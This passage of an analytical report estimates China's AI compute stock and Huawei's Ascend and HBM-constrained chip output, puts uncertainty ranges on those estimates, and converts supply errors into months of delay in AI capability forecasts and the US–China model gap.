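The next table shows each source's share of China's compute stock at the end of 2025, first using ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate and then Epoch AI's. The last column shows recent yearly additions.

| Source | Share, ChinaTalk | Share, with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | Recent additions, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 16% | 15% | 70,000–95,000 from one quarter of 2026 |
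| Smuggled accelerators | 16% | 22% | 480,000 in 2025 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 32% | 30% | 880,000 in 2026, Huawei only |
| Chips rented abroad | 36% | 34% | No reliable estimate |

The total is 2.8 million H100-equivalents with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure and about 3 million with Epoch AI's. In a separate ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated the stock from the needs of China's AI models and also got about 2.8 million.

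A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, close to ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

TSMC's dies could account for all of Huawei's roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, so up to a quarter of China's total compute may come from that stockpile. SMIC's share of past supply could therefore be small even if its share of new supply is large.

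The stock changes from year to year according to

*Stock at year's end = stock at the start + chips added − chips retired or no longer rented*

Huawei's estimated output for 2026 nearly equals the total that Chinese companies had supplied by the end of 2025, so domestic chips could soon make up a much larger share. The stock can also shrink when rentals end, even if no chips are scrapped. If the new US rule ended all the foreign rentals that ChinaTalk estimates, Huawei would need about 14 months at its 2026 rate to replace their arithmetic speed.

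## Combining the parts into an estimate with a range

Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei combines wafers, yields, stockpiles and smuggling into one production figure. It starts with the memory supply and calculates, for each source, which Ascend chip can use the memory, how many of those chips it would fill, and how much computing power they add.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
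|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably no HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Old foreign stock, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The unit counts and the total come from Epoch AI, and the split of computing power is calculated from the chips' speeds. The 910C makes up 29% of the units but almost 40% of the computing power, so when the old memory runs out, Huawei will lose a larger share of its computing power than of its units.

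Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, because Nvidia makes four times as many chips and each is on average six to seven times as fast. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches 6%.

The rows rest on very different kinds of evidence: a reported production plan for the 950PR, a stockpile estimate for the 910C, and two distributors' unexplained revenue for the smuggled memory. Only the 240,000 figure is calculated from wafers and yields, and it accounts for 14% of the computing power, so even a large error in CXMT's yield would change the 2026 total only modestly.

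Epoch AI notes that its total matches the shipments the Wall Street Journal reported. The match is weaker support than it seems, because half of Epoch AI's total comes from a Huawei plan.

### From memory wafers to accelerators

The figure for Chinese HBM depends on SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT's HBM lines will grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) expect HBM's share of the company's wafer capacity to rise from 2% to a fifth over that period.

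Wang and colleagues' forecast of CXMT's HBM production is partly a forecast about politics, because they assume the Chinese government will push the company to convert more lines to HBM even though ordinary memory is more profitable. They calculate that a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a much higher margin. CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in the first quarter of 2026, almost entirely on ordinary memory. Its share prospectus doesn't mention HBM, and the 29.5 billion yuan the company plans to raise will go to its memory production lines and DRAM research. The prospectus doesn't commit CXMT to a large HBM expansion, but it doesn't rule one out, since the company is also paying for an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai.

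Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon, Alibaba and others compete for it. All of XMC's much smaller output goes to Huawei. The calculation is then

*Accelerators = wafers × Huawei's share × stacks per perfect wafer × stack yield ÷ stacks per package × packaging yield*

Epoch AI lists its parameters in a separate input sheet, but its published results are enough to infer its approximate stack yield. About 111,000 CXMT wafers can become accelerators in 2026, after the timing adjustments below. Huawei's share is 83,000, and XMC adds 11,000, for a total of 94,000. To finish 240,000 950DTs with four stacks each and a packaging yield of 80%, Huawei needs 1.2 million good stacks, or just under 13 per wafer. If a perfect wafer holds 52 stacks, as estimated earlier, the stack yield is about 24%.

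Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume almost exactly that for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, with yields of 35% on the wafer and 70% in stacking, or about 25% overall. The press reports of 20–30% for HBM3E came months later, so they give the assumption some separate support.

The unit count also depends on whether Huawei builds the 96 GB or the 144 GB version of the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes the 96 GB version. Huawei lists the same memory bandwidth for both, which suggests that the smaller version has four shorter stacks rather than four full-height stacks with one disabled. Disabling a stack would leave 108 GB and cut the bandwidth by a quarter. Eight-layer stacks also suit CXMT better than 12-layer ones. If Huawei built the 144 GB version, the same memory dies would supply only 160,000 chips, and fewer still after the extra losses from taller stacks.

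### Why year-end capacity overstates output

Wang and colleagues give year-end rates rather than averages, and Epoch AI allows five months from memory wafer to accelerator. Adjusting for these two factors changes the estimate by a different amount each year. The table assumes that capacity grows linearly between year-ends, that CXMT uses all of its capacity, and that CXMT ran 5,000 wafers a month in late 2025.

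| Year | Year-end rate × 12 | Wafers started in the year | Wafers that become accelerators in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 360,000 | 210,000 | 111,000 |
| 2027 | 660,000 | 510,000 | 385,000 |
| 2028 | 1,200,000 | 930,000 | 726,000 |

For 2026, using the average rate instead of the year-end rate cuts the wafer count by a factor of 1.7. The five-month lag cuts it by another factor of 1.9, for a combined factor of 3.2. Epoch AI's own fourfold cut would leave about 90,000 wafers and raise the implied stack yield from 24% to 30%. Its cut may be larger because its model has less HBM production in late 2025, or a ramp that speeds up later in 2026.

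The correction shrinks to a factor of 1.7 by 2028 because capacity is then growing more slowly in percentage terms. Timing matters most at the start of a ramp, when people most want a forecast.

Small changes in the lag have a large effect on the 2026 wafer count. A three-month lag would raise it to 144,000, and a seven-month lag would cut it to 86,000. If CXMT's whole expansion ran three months late, the count would fall by 31% in 2026 and 19% in 2027.

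A delay looks likely, given Downing's report that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November. If memory wafers take five months to become accelerators, those started in November won't be ready until about April 2027. Any 950DTs that Huawei finished with Chinese memory in 2026 must have used trial output or an earlier product, so the 240,000 figure is probably too high.

Lags also depend on which production step they are measured from. In its dataset on chip components for US companies, Epoch AI assumes that memory goes into a package eight weeks before the finished chip is sold. That is compatible with a five-month lag for China, because it leaves out the time needed to make the memory. But applying a two-month lag to CXMT's wafer starts would overcount wafers for 2026 by almost 50%.

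Logic wafers need a separate lag from memory wafers. JP Morgan estimates an eight-month lag for Ascend, so an accelerator finished at the end of December would combine logic wafers from April with memory wafers from July.

### What the gap with Nvidia consists of

With memory from all its sources, Huawei produces about 26 times less computing power than Nvidia in 2026, and with Chinese HBM alone, nearly 200 times less. Epoch AI splits the larger gap into differences in how much working HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

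| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7× | 9.1× |
| Total computing power | About 200× | About 100× |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96× | 2.9× |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71× | 32× |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the 73-fold figure. If all of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips carry 288 GB of memory, as its B300 does, they contain 1.7 billion GB. Huawei's 240,000 chips, at 96 GB each, contain 23 million GB, about 74 times less. The ratio reflects both the wafers that memory makers allocate to HBM and the share lost in producing working accelerators.

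Epoch AI puts Huawei's output from Chinese HBM at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, or more precisely about 0.5% in 2026 and 1% in 2028. Huawei's annual output rises about eightfold, to just under 1 million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's grows to nearly 100 million.

The 2028 figure depends on a large improvement in yield or memory density. To test its results, Epoch AI imagines Huawei smuggling ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, and values that memory at just over $40 billion, or $15 per gigabyte. This implies a domestic supply of about 270 million GB, 12 times the 2026 figure. But the number of wafers going to Huawei rises only about sixfold, so each wafer has to supply twice as much usable memory, as it would if stack yield rose from 25% to 50%. A 50% yield is the low end of what Chinese industry observers expect by mid-2027. If yield reached only 30%, with the same memory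 density, Huawei would have about 40% less HBM in 2028 than Epoch AI projects.

Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte rises from 2.7 to 9.1 mainly because it plans to put less memory on each chip. Its Rubin Ultra chip was first reported to have 1 TB, but more recent reports describe versions with as little as 192 GB, because Nvidia is short of memory too. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB. Using less memory per chip lets Nvidia build more accelerators from the same supply of HBM. If Rubin Ultra had 1 TB and HBM still limited Nvidia's output, the advantage per gigabyte would fall to about 2.3 and the total gap to about 25-fold. With Chinese production unchanged, Huawei's share would then be 4% instead of 1%.

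By Epoch AI's estimates, more memory would not let Huawei match Nvidia's output this decade. Even in the tenfold smuggling scenario, which Epoch AI considers implausible, Huawei would produce about 11 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 11% of Nvidia's output. For 2030, Epoch AI supposes that China runs 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM, 18 times the HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents. The 2030 estimate is much rougher because it uses assumed values for the speed and memory of a chip whose specifications Huawei hasn't published.

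### Putting a range on the estimate

A supply estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers, so it helps to describe each error as a factor. A 90% range of ×/÷1.5 means the true value has a 90% chance of lying between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

Reasonable illustrative ranges for the domestic-HBM calculation in 2026 are ×/÷1.5 for memory wafers, ×/÷1.6 for stack yield and ×/÷1.15 for packaging yield. These give 74,000 to 167,000 wafers, a stack yield of 15–38% and a packaging yield of 70–92%.

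If the three errors are independent, they partly cancel. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and independent errors add by their squares:

*Combined factor = exp(√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.6)² + (ln 1.15)²))*

The natural logarithms of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.15 are 0.41, 0.47 and 0.14. Their squares add up to about 0.40, the square root is 0.64, and exp(0.64) is 1.9. The rule is exact if the errors follow lognormal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale. If the errors always go in the same direction by the same relative amount, the combined factor is 1.5 × 1.6 × 1.15, or about 2.8.

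| Errors | Combined factor | Range around 240,000 950DTs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.9 | 127,000–453,000 |
| Fully correlated | 2.8 | 87,000–662,000 |

Squaring the errors gives the largest ones most of the weight. Knowing the packaging yield exactly would narrow the independent range only from ×/÷1.89 to ×/÷1.86, while knowing the stack yield exactly would narrow it to about ×/÷1.5. If there is time to investigate only one of these inputs, stack yield is the best choice.

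Assuming the errors are independent is probably too optimistic. Tighter controls on equipment would reduce both CXMT's wafer capacity and its yield, and SemiAnalysis supplies estimates of both. But fast expansion adds new lines with poor yields, so more wafers could mean a lower average yield. The combined factor would be about 2.2 if the errors in wafers and stack yield had a correlation of 0.5, and 1.6 if the correlation were −0.5, so a factor of two is a sensible default.

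The delay at CXMT is clearer as a separate scenario than as part of a symmetrical range. If almost no Chinese HBM reached accelerators in 2026, the result would be close to zero, far below either range in the table, and Huawei's total would fall from 1.5 million units to about 1.26 million.

When an estimate adds several sources together, independent errors partly cancel because one source can fall short while another does better than expected. Suppose the 90% ranges are ×/÷1.3 for the 950PR, ×/÷1.7 for the 910C, ×/÷1.9 for 950DTs with Chinese HBM and ×/÷3 for those with smuggled HBM. If these errors are independent, the total is about 1.2 to 2.0 million units, which is a narrower range in percentage terms than for any of the HBM chips. If the errors all go in the same direction, the range is 1.0 to 2.4 million. In H100-equivalents, the ranges are 0.7–1.2 million and 0.6–1.4 million, respectively.

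Outside evidence for the stockpile narrows the 910C range. Epoch AI estimates that about $2.65 billion of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 did not go to the four largest US accelerator designers. At $12–15 per gigabyte, the 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly rushed to China in December would account for $1.3–1.7 billion of that. The amount not going to those four companies fell to $940 million in the next quarter, when the controls were in force. These figures are consistent with a large Chinese stockpile but don't show how much of it Huawei received.

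A fair range for Huawei's 2026 production is 1.0 to 2.0 million Ascends, or 0.6 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The upper end is lower than in the fully correlated case because the known problems would mostly reduce production. Chinese HBM is late, and half the units depend on a plan that SMIC may not be able to meet. The top of this range is about 5% of Nvidia's output.

For more complicated models, a Monte Carlo simulation is easier than a formula, and the middle 90% of its results gives the range. Epoch AI runs one for US chips, with a low, middle and high value for each die yield, packaging yield and price.

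It also checks whether the results are physically possible. For 2025 as a whole, the US designers used more HBM than the world produced in about 5% of its runs, and more advanced packaging than TSMC could supply in almost none. Single quarters failed the check more often because they are more sensitive to timing. A simulation of Huawei should include the same check against SMIC's wafer output.

### When two limits are close

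The supply calculation takes the smallest of several limits, so using a middle estimate for each one can give too high an answer. Suppose there is an equal chance that memory will be enough for 200,000 or 400,000 accelerators, and that the same is independently true of logic dies. Each limit averages 300,000, so using the averages gives 300,000 accelerators. But Huawei can make 400,000 only if both limits are high, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it makes 200,000. Average output is therefore 250,000, and the estimate from averages is 20% too high.

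The effect is similar with continuous ranges. If memory and logic have the same median and independent 90% ranges of ×/÷1.9, average output is about 15% below that median, and median output is about 19% below it. If the logic median is 50% higher than the memory median, median output is 6% below the memory median. If it is double the memory median, the gap is under 2%. A simulation avoids the problem if it takes the smallest limit in each run instead of averaging the limits first.

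How much this matters for Huawei depends on whose wafer figures are right. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need roughly 2,700 to 4,600 wafers a month, using the earlier estimate of 24 to 41 good pairs of dies per wafer. If SMIC allocates 7,000 wafers a month to Ascend, as Morgan Stanley expected for 2025, the supply of logic dies exceeds that need by at least 50%, and the overstatement is small. If JP Morgan's estimate of Huawei's dies is right, logic is already the tighter limit, and Epoch AI's total is too high simply because Huawei has too few logic dies to reach it.

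If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, memory would probably hold its output well below what its logic supply allows through 2028. Just under 1 million H100-equivalents would take about a million Ascend 960s, each twice as fast as a 950. SMIC will make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so each 960 probably needs about twice the silicon. At the middle-case yield for the end of 2027, a wafer would provide dies for 19 of these chips, and Huawei would need about 5,500 wafers a month. That is just over a quarter of the lowest estimate of China's advanced output. Logic is more likely to become the limit if Huawei keeps making chips without HBM or obtains a lot of foreign memory.

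The tightest limit can also change within a year. Epoch AI estimates that the four US designers used 98–99% of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025. By the end of 2025, they were using 84% of it but 97% of the world's HBM. The packaging shortage might not have shown up in a model that used only annual totals.

If HBM runs short, Huawei can put more of its logic dies into 950PRs, so its output depends less on the smallest limit than the formula implies.

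### How earlier forecasts compare

Forecasts of Huawei's AI chip output for 2025 differed by a factor of four. The lowest, 200,000, came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US export-control official. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports his figure as a number of Ascend chips, while Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) presents it as a maximum for "advanced" AI chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000.

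| Source | Figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Advanced AI chips that Huawei can make |
| Epoch AI, earlier article | 400,000 | Huawei's reported target for the 910B and 910C |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | Ascends shipped, with dies from TSMC or SMIC |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | Ascends produced, with parts from any source |

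Kessler's figure may differ by a factor of four because he was counting something else. The 600,000 to 650,000 Chinese-made dies in JP Morgan's estimate would be enough for about 300,000 910Cs. If a quarter failed in packaging, 225,000 to 245,000 would work, which is close to Kessler's figure. If he meant 910Cs made with Chinese dies, most of the gap comes from leaving out TSMC's dies and the older 910B. Patel and colleagues themselves wrote that Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC stockpile.

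Neither news report gives Kessler's definition, so this explanation is only a possibility. He also runs the controls, and a low number would make them look effective, although he warned at the same hearing against "a false sense of security".

JP Morgan and Patel and colleagues differ fourfold in their forecasts of SMIC's output of Ascend dies, and this gap is harder to explain away. Both were forecasting dies from Chinese factories for the same company and year, so they must have assumed different wafer allocations, different yields or both.

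Forecasts can also agree on the number of chips but imply different amounts of computing power. In 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Chinese HBM to support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend chips in 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 240,000. But the earlier forecast was for 910Cs with eight HBM stacks each, and Epoch AI's is for 950DTs with four. In H100-equivalents, the earlier forecast is about 190,000 to 230,000, compared with Epoch AI's 120,000. Both forecasts also rely on SemiAnalysis, which supplies Epoch AI's wafer figures. If Chinese HBM was as late as Downing's report suggests, both are too high.

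Other forecasts are compatible with Epoch AI's, even though the totals differ. Patel and colleagues expected fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figure is 1.5 million, but only about 750,000 of those chips use HBM.

Estimates for companies that publish their finances differ much less. Epoch AI's figures for TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2025 are 4–13% above SemiAnalysis's, depending on the quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's packaging wafers for 2024 is 187,000, compared with JP Morgan's 192,000. The gap is wider for Google in 2025, at 81,000 against 96,000, possibly because JP Morgan counts all the chips that Google's design partner Broadcom makes, including some for other customers.

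No published estimate of Ascend production is an audited count. Epoch AI's 800,000 for 2025 also comes from a model, so its closeness to SemiAnalysis's 805,000 doesn't confirm either number. Bloomberg's sources implied less than half as many 910Cs that year as Patel and colleagues estimated. Epoch AI could test its method for Nvidia against a $1.9 billion write-down on H20 chips, but nothing comparable is public for Ascend. It converted the write-down into 600,000–700,000 units, the same number that others had reported.

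ChinaTalk's two matching estimates of China's total compute are a better test of agreement, because their authors worked separately and compared results only at the end. But ChinaTalk claims only that the figure is right to within an order of magnitude. If each estimate had a 90% range of a factor of three either way, the two would land within 10% of each other only about one time in 12, so either the methods are more accurate than their authors claim or the match was luck.

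## How far better supply estimates would move AI capability forecasts

Huawei's 2026 production is probably between 0.6 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Forecasters of AI capabilities may not need to narrow that range, because production affects a model's capability only through several other quantities, some of which are just as uncertain.

### From chips to a trained model

Each year's production adds to a country's stock of chips. One developer controls part of the stock, uses part of its share for a training run, and gets only part of the chips' rated speed. The size of the run is therefore

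*Training compute = stock × developer's share × share used for the run × utilisation × rated speed × time*

where utilisation is the fraction of the rated speed that the run achieves. Better training methods get more capability from the same arithmetic, so forecasters often multiply again:

*Effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency*

Suppose a Chinese developer controls a tenth of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count and uses 40% of its share for one training run. Those 112,000 H100-equivalents, at 10¹⁵ operations per second each and 30% utilisation, would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, thinks OpenAI did a run of about that size in 2024, using 100,000 H100s for four months. In this example, the developer could match that run with only 4% of the compute available to China.

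*Compute Forecast* is a supplement to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. It includes a guess at how a leading American company would divide its compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
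| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 4% |

Dean calls these figures exploratory, and the last column assumes that AI is by then doing much of the company's research. But the table shows how much a developer can change the size of a training run without buying more chips.

Utilisation is uncertain too. Dean assumes 40% for one set of figures and 30% for another. The range is wider for Huawei's chips, since DeepSeek's attempt to train on them produced no finished model. Epoch AI adds that China's domestic chips are scattered across many developers and prone to defects, which makes large training runs harder, though not impossible.

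### Converting a supply error into time

Capability forecasts usually take the form of dates, so it helps to express a supply error in months. Suppose the compute used at the frontier grows by a factor of *g* each year, and actual supply is *k* times smaller than the estimate at every date. Developers then need an extra *k*-fold growth to reach any given level, which delays them by

*Delay in years = ln k ÷ ln g*

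With an illustrative *g* of 4.5, a factor of 2 in compute corresponds to about five and a half months of growth, and a factor of 25 to a little over two years. The latest measured rate is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

Chip supply grows more slowly than that. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Training runs can outgrow the stock for a while because developers can use more of their chips at once and train for longer. When developers can't do more of either, *g* will fall towards the growth rate of the stock, and the same error will shift forecasts by more time.

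| Growth per year | What grows at that rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 4 | Factor of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Frontier training compute | 5 months | 10 months | 24 months |
| 3.4× | A leading company's compute, in Dean's forecast | 7 months | 14 months | 32 months |
| 3× | World stock in 2025 | 8 months | 15 months | 35 months |
| 2.5× | Computing power of new chips | 9 months | 18 months | 42 months |

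The formula gives an upper bound on the delay if algorithms keep improving at the same pace regardless of supply. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing fivefold a year, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A factor of 2 then means a delay of three months, and a factor of 25 means about 13 months. A developer can shorten the delay further by serving fewer customers or outbidding other buyers to protect its training run from a shortage.

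The formula is exact if algorithms improve only through experiments on the same chips. A supply path that is *k* times lower at every date is the same path delayed, so everything that depends on it is delayed by the same amount.

The formula gives a lower bound when the error is in the growth rate, because overestimating how fast yields improve creates an error that grows every year, while miscounting the dies in a stockpile creates a fixed one. A tenfold increase in compute takes 17 months at fivefold annual growth and 30 months at 2.5-fold annual growth. A hundredfold increase takes 34 and 60 months, respectively.

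The next table applies the formula to China. It starts from ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock at the end of 2025, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and adds only Huawei's 2026 production. Counting other purchases would make the first two effects smaller.

| Uncertainty | High ÷ low | Shift at 5× growth | Shift at 2.5× growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM stack yield in 2026, if doubled | 1.03 | 1 week | 2 weeks |
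| Huawei's 2026 production, 0.6–1.2 million | 1.18 | 5 weeks | 9 weeks |
| ChinaTalk's range for the stock, 1.8–4.8 million | 2.7 | 7 months | 13 months |

Even doubling CXMT's yield would move a forecast of Chinese capability in 2026 by no more than a couple of weeks, because Chinese HBM goes into so few of the chips. Better information about rented and smuggled chips could move the forecast by months. Yield estimates would matter more if the United States closed off those sources. If China relied mainly on new chips from its own factories, a factor of two in yield would eventually move the forecast by the full five to nine months.

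### Forecasts that take compute as an input

Dean estimates the world's supply of AI compute from the production of wafers, advanced packaging and HBM, mostly at TSMC and SK Hynix. In this forecast, the stock grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. The leading company's share also grows about 1.5-fold a year, so its compute grows 3.4-fold a year.

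Yields affect this forecast only through one adjustment. Dean expects packaging and HBM capacity to double each year, then divides that growth by 1.2 because lower yields, changes to production lines and taller memory stacks are making manufacturing harder. Without this adjustment, chip production in the third year would be about 73% higher. At 3.4-fold annual growth, that increase equals at most five months of growth, and the actual effect would be smaller because many of the chips in use by then would be older.

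The forecast treats China as a share of the world's compute and doesn't model its factories or their yields. That share stays at roughly 13%, but the part devoted to the most advanced AI rises from 2–3% of the world's compute to 12%, as China concentrates its chips on a single national effort. This increase of at least fourfold equals ten months or more of growth at the frontier's rate. The forecast depends far more on this political assumption about concentrating chips than on SMIC's yield.

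Dean forecast that the world's stock of AI compute would slightly more than double in 2025, from 8.5 million to 18 million, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which estimates each region's share of compute through 2031, draws heavily on Dean's work, so the two shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecasts for reasons that have little to do with chips. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the project lowered its expectations of how much AI would speed up research before that point. If chip supply grows fivefold a year, it would have to be at least 125 times smaller than expected to cause a three-year delay. The new model takes compute growth as an input and doesn't break it down into wafers and yields. Forecasts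 have since moved again, and *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) cites recent updates, one of them from the same project, that suggest shorter timelines.

Whitfill and colleagues ask what would happen if compute growth slowed. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in the time it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Their theory has two equations:

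*Y = F(A × C)*

*dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ*

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the compute used for research experiments. A higher *λ* means additional experiments help more, and a higher *β* means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. Once growth is steady, *A* grows at *λ/β* times the growth rate of *E*.

Both time horizons and compute grew exponentially at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues show that this fits their equations only if *F* is a power law, in which case the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizons. These rates are logarithmic, so half of fivefold growth is about 2.2-fold growth (the square root of 5), and a seven-month doubling time would become 14 months.

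They tested the power law on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each containing models of different sizes trained with the same methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizons that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. Correcting for how well each model's training data suited its size raised this to 95%. They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens slightly at the top.

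The paper illustrates the effect with OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, models reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Time horizons have grown faster since the paper came out, so these dates are outdated. But a slowdown still delays distant milestones more than near ones, because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after the slowdown begins.

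Whitfill and colleagues convert dollars into compute by assuming that price-performance keeps improving at its past rate. They don't model yields either, so poor yields would affect their forecast only by raising chip prices. Epoch AI reports that the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year and that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, which together give roughly the fivefold growth in training compute. If yield problems cut the yearly gain in performance per dollar from 49% to 25%, compute would grow about 4.4-fold a year, and time horizons would grow about a tenth more slowly.

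Some evidence points against such a tight link between compute and capability. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year. The rate for models that don't reason is 6 points a year. Over roughly the same period, growth in the computing power of new chips slowed from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. Frontier training compute stayed on its trend, so these figures don't disprove a tight link. But they suggest that a new training method sped up progress more than slower growth in chip supply held it back.

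The theory also leaves out the possibility that AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without more compute for experiments. Whitfill and colleagues say that if this happened, their forecast would no longer apply and chip supply would matter less than they estimate.

### Why Chinese models trail by months

Chinese models are much less than two years behind American ones, the gap the formula would predict if Huawei's 25-fold shortfall against Nvidia were the only difference between the two countries.

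Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and measures how long the best Chinese models took to catch up. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NDTV reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. Other researchers compare closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, this comparison indirectly measures China's position. *How far behind are open models?* compares the two groups on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a closed model first reached the same score as an open-weight one.

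| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| NDTV, on the UK institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models | 4–6 months on public benchmarks, 8–10 on private ones |
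| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

Part of the spread comes from how each source defines the gap. Epoch AI reports that open models are four months behind and also 8 points behind, although gaining 8 points takes about seven months at 14 points a year. Both figures can be true because scores rise in jumps. A much better closed model widens the gap in points at once, but the gap in months is counted from the day closed models passed the open model's score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's models and compare the lines, which avoids this problem but can hide a real change in the trend.

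The gap also depends on the test. It is wider on private benchmarks, which suggests that some developers tune their models to the public ones, and it varies by subject. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, the American models produced full exploits for 20 and Kimi K3 for none. CAISI cautions that its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is less certain than its scores for other models because it comes from that benchmark alone.

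Chinese models trailed US models by roughly four to eight months in 2026, though on one index the best Chinese model was closer than that at the end of the year. The formula's estimate of two years is far too long, mainly because Huawei's output is a poor measure of the compute available to Chinese developers, who also have chips from earlier years, many of them foreign. Epoch AI estimates that China has 10% of the world's AI compute and the United States has 72%, which is about a sevenfold difference. With ChinaTalk's estimate of 14% for China, which includes chips rented abroad, the difference is about fivefold.

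| Comparison | Difference | Lag from compute alone | Lag if both sides share better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's and Nvidia's 2026 output | 25× | 24 months | 13 months |
| Compute in China and in the US | 7× | 15 months | 8 months |
| The same, with chips China rents abroad | 5× | 12 months | 7 months |

The third column uses the frontier's fivefold growth, and the last uses 17.5-fold growth in effective compute. The times in the last column are much shorter because they also account for more efficient methods. Over eight months, for example, the leader's training runs grow 2.9-fold and methods become 2.3 times as efficient. A developer eight months behind can therefore match the model the leader trained eight months ago with about a seventh of the compute in the leader's newest run.

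The match with the measured gap is partly luck, because these growth rates are rough. But the calculation shows that a lag of seven or eight months is compatible with a large shortage of chips. Counting all the compute China can use, not just Huawei's output, cuts the expected lag from 24 months to 12. The further five-month reduction depends on Chinese developers keeping up with frontier algorithms despite having fewer chips for experiments.

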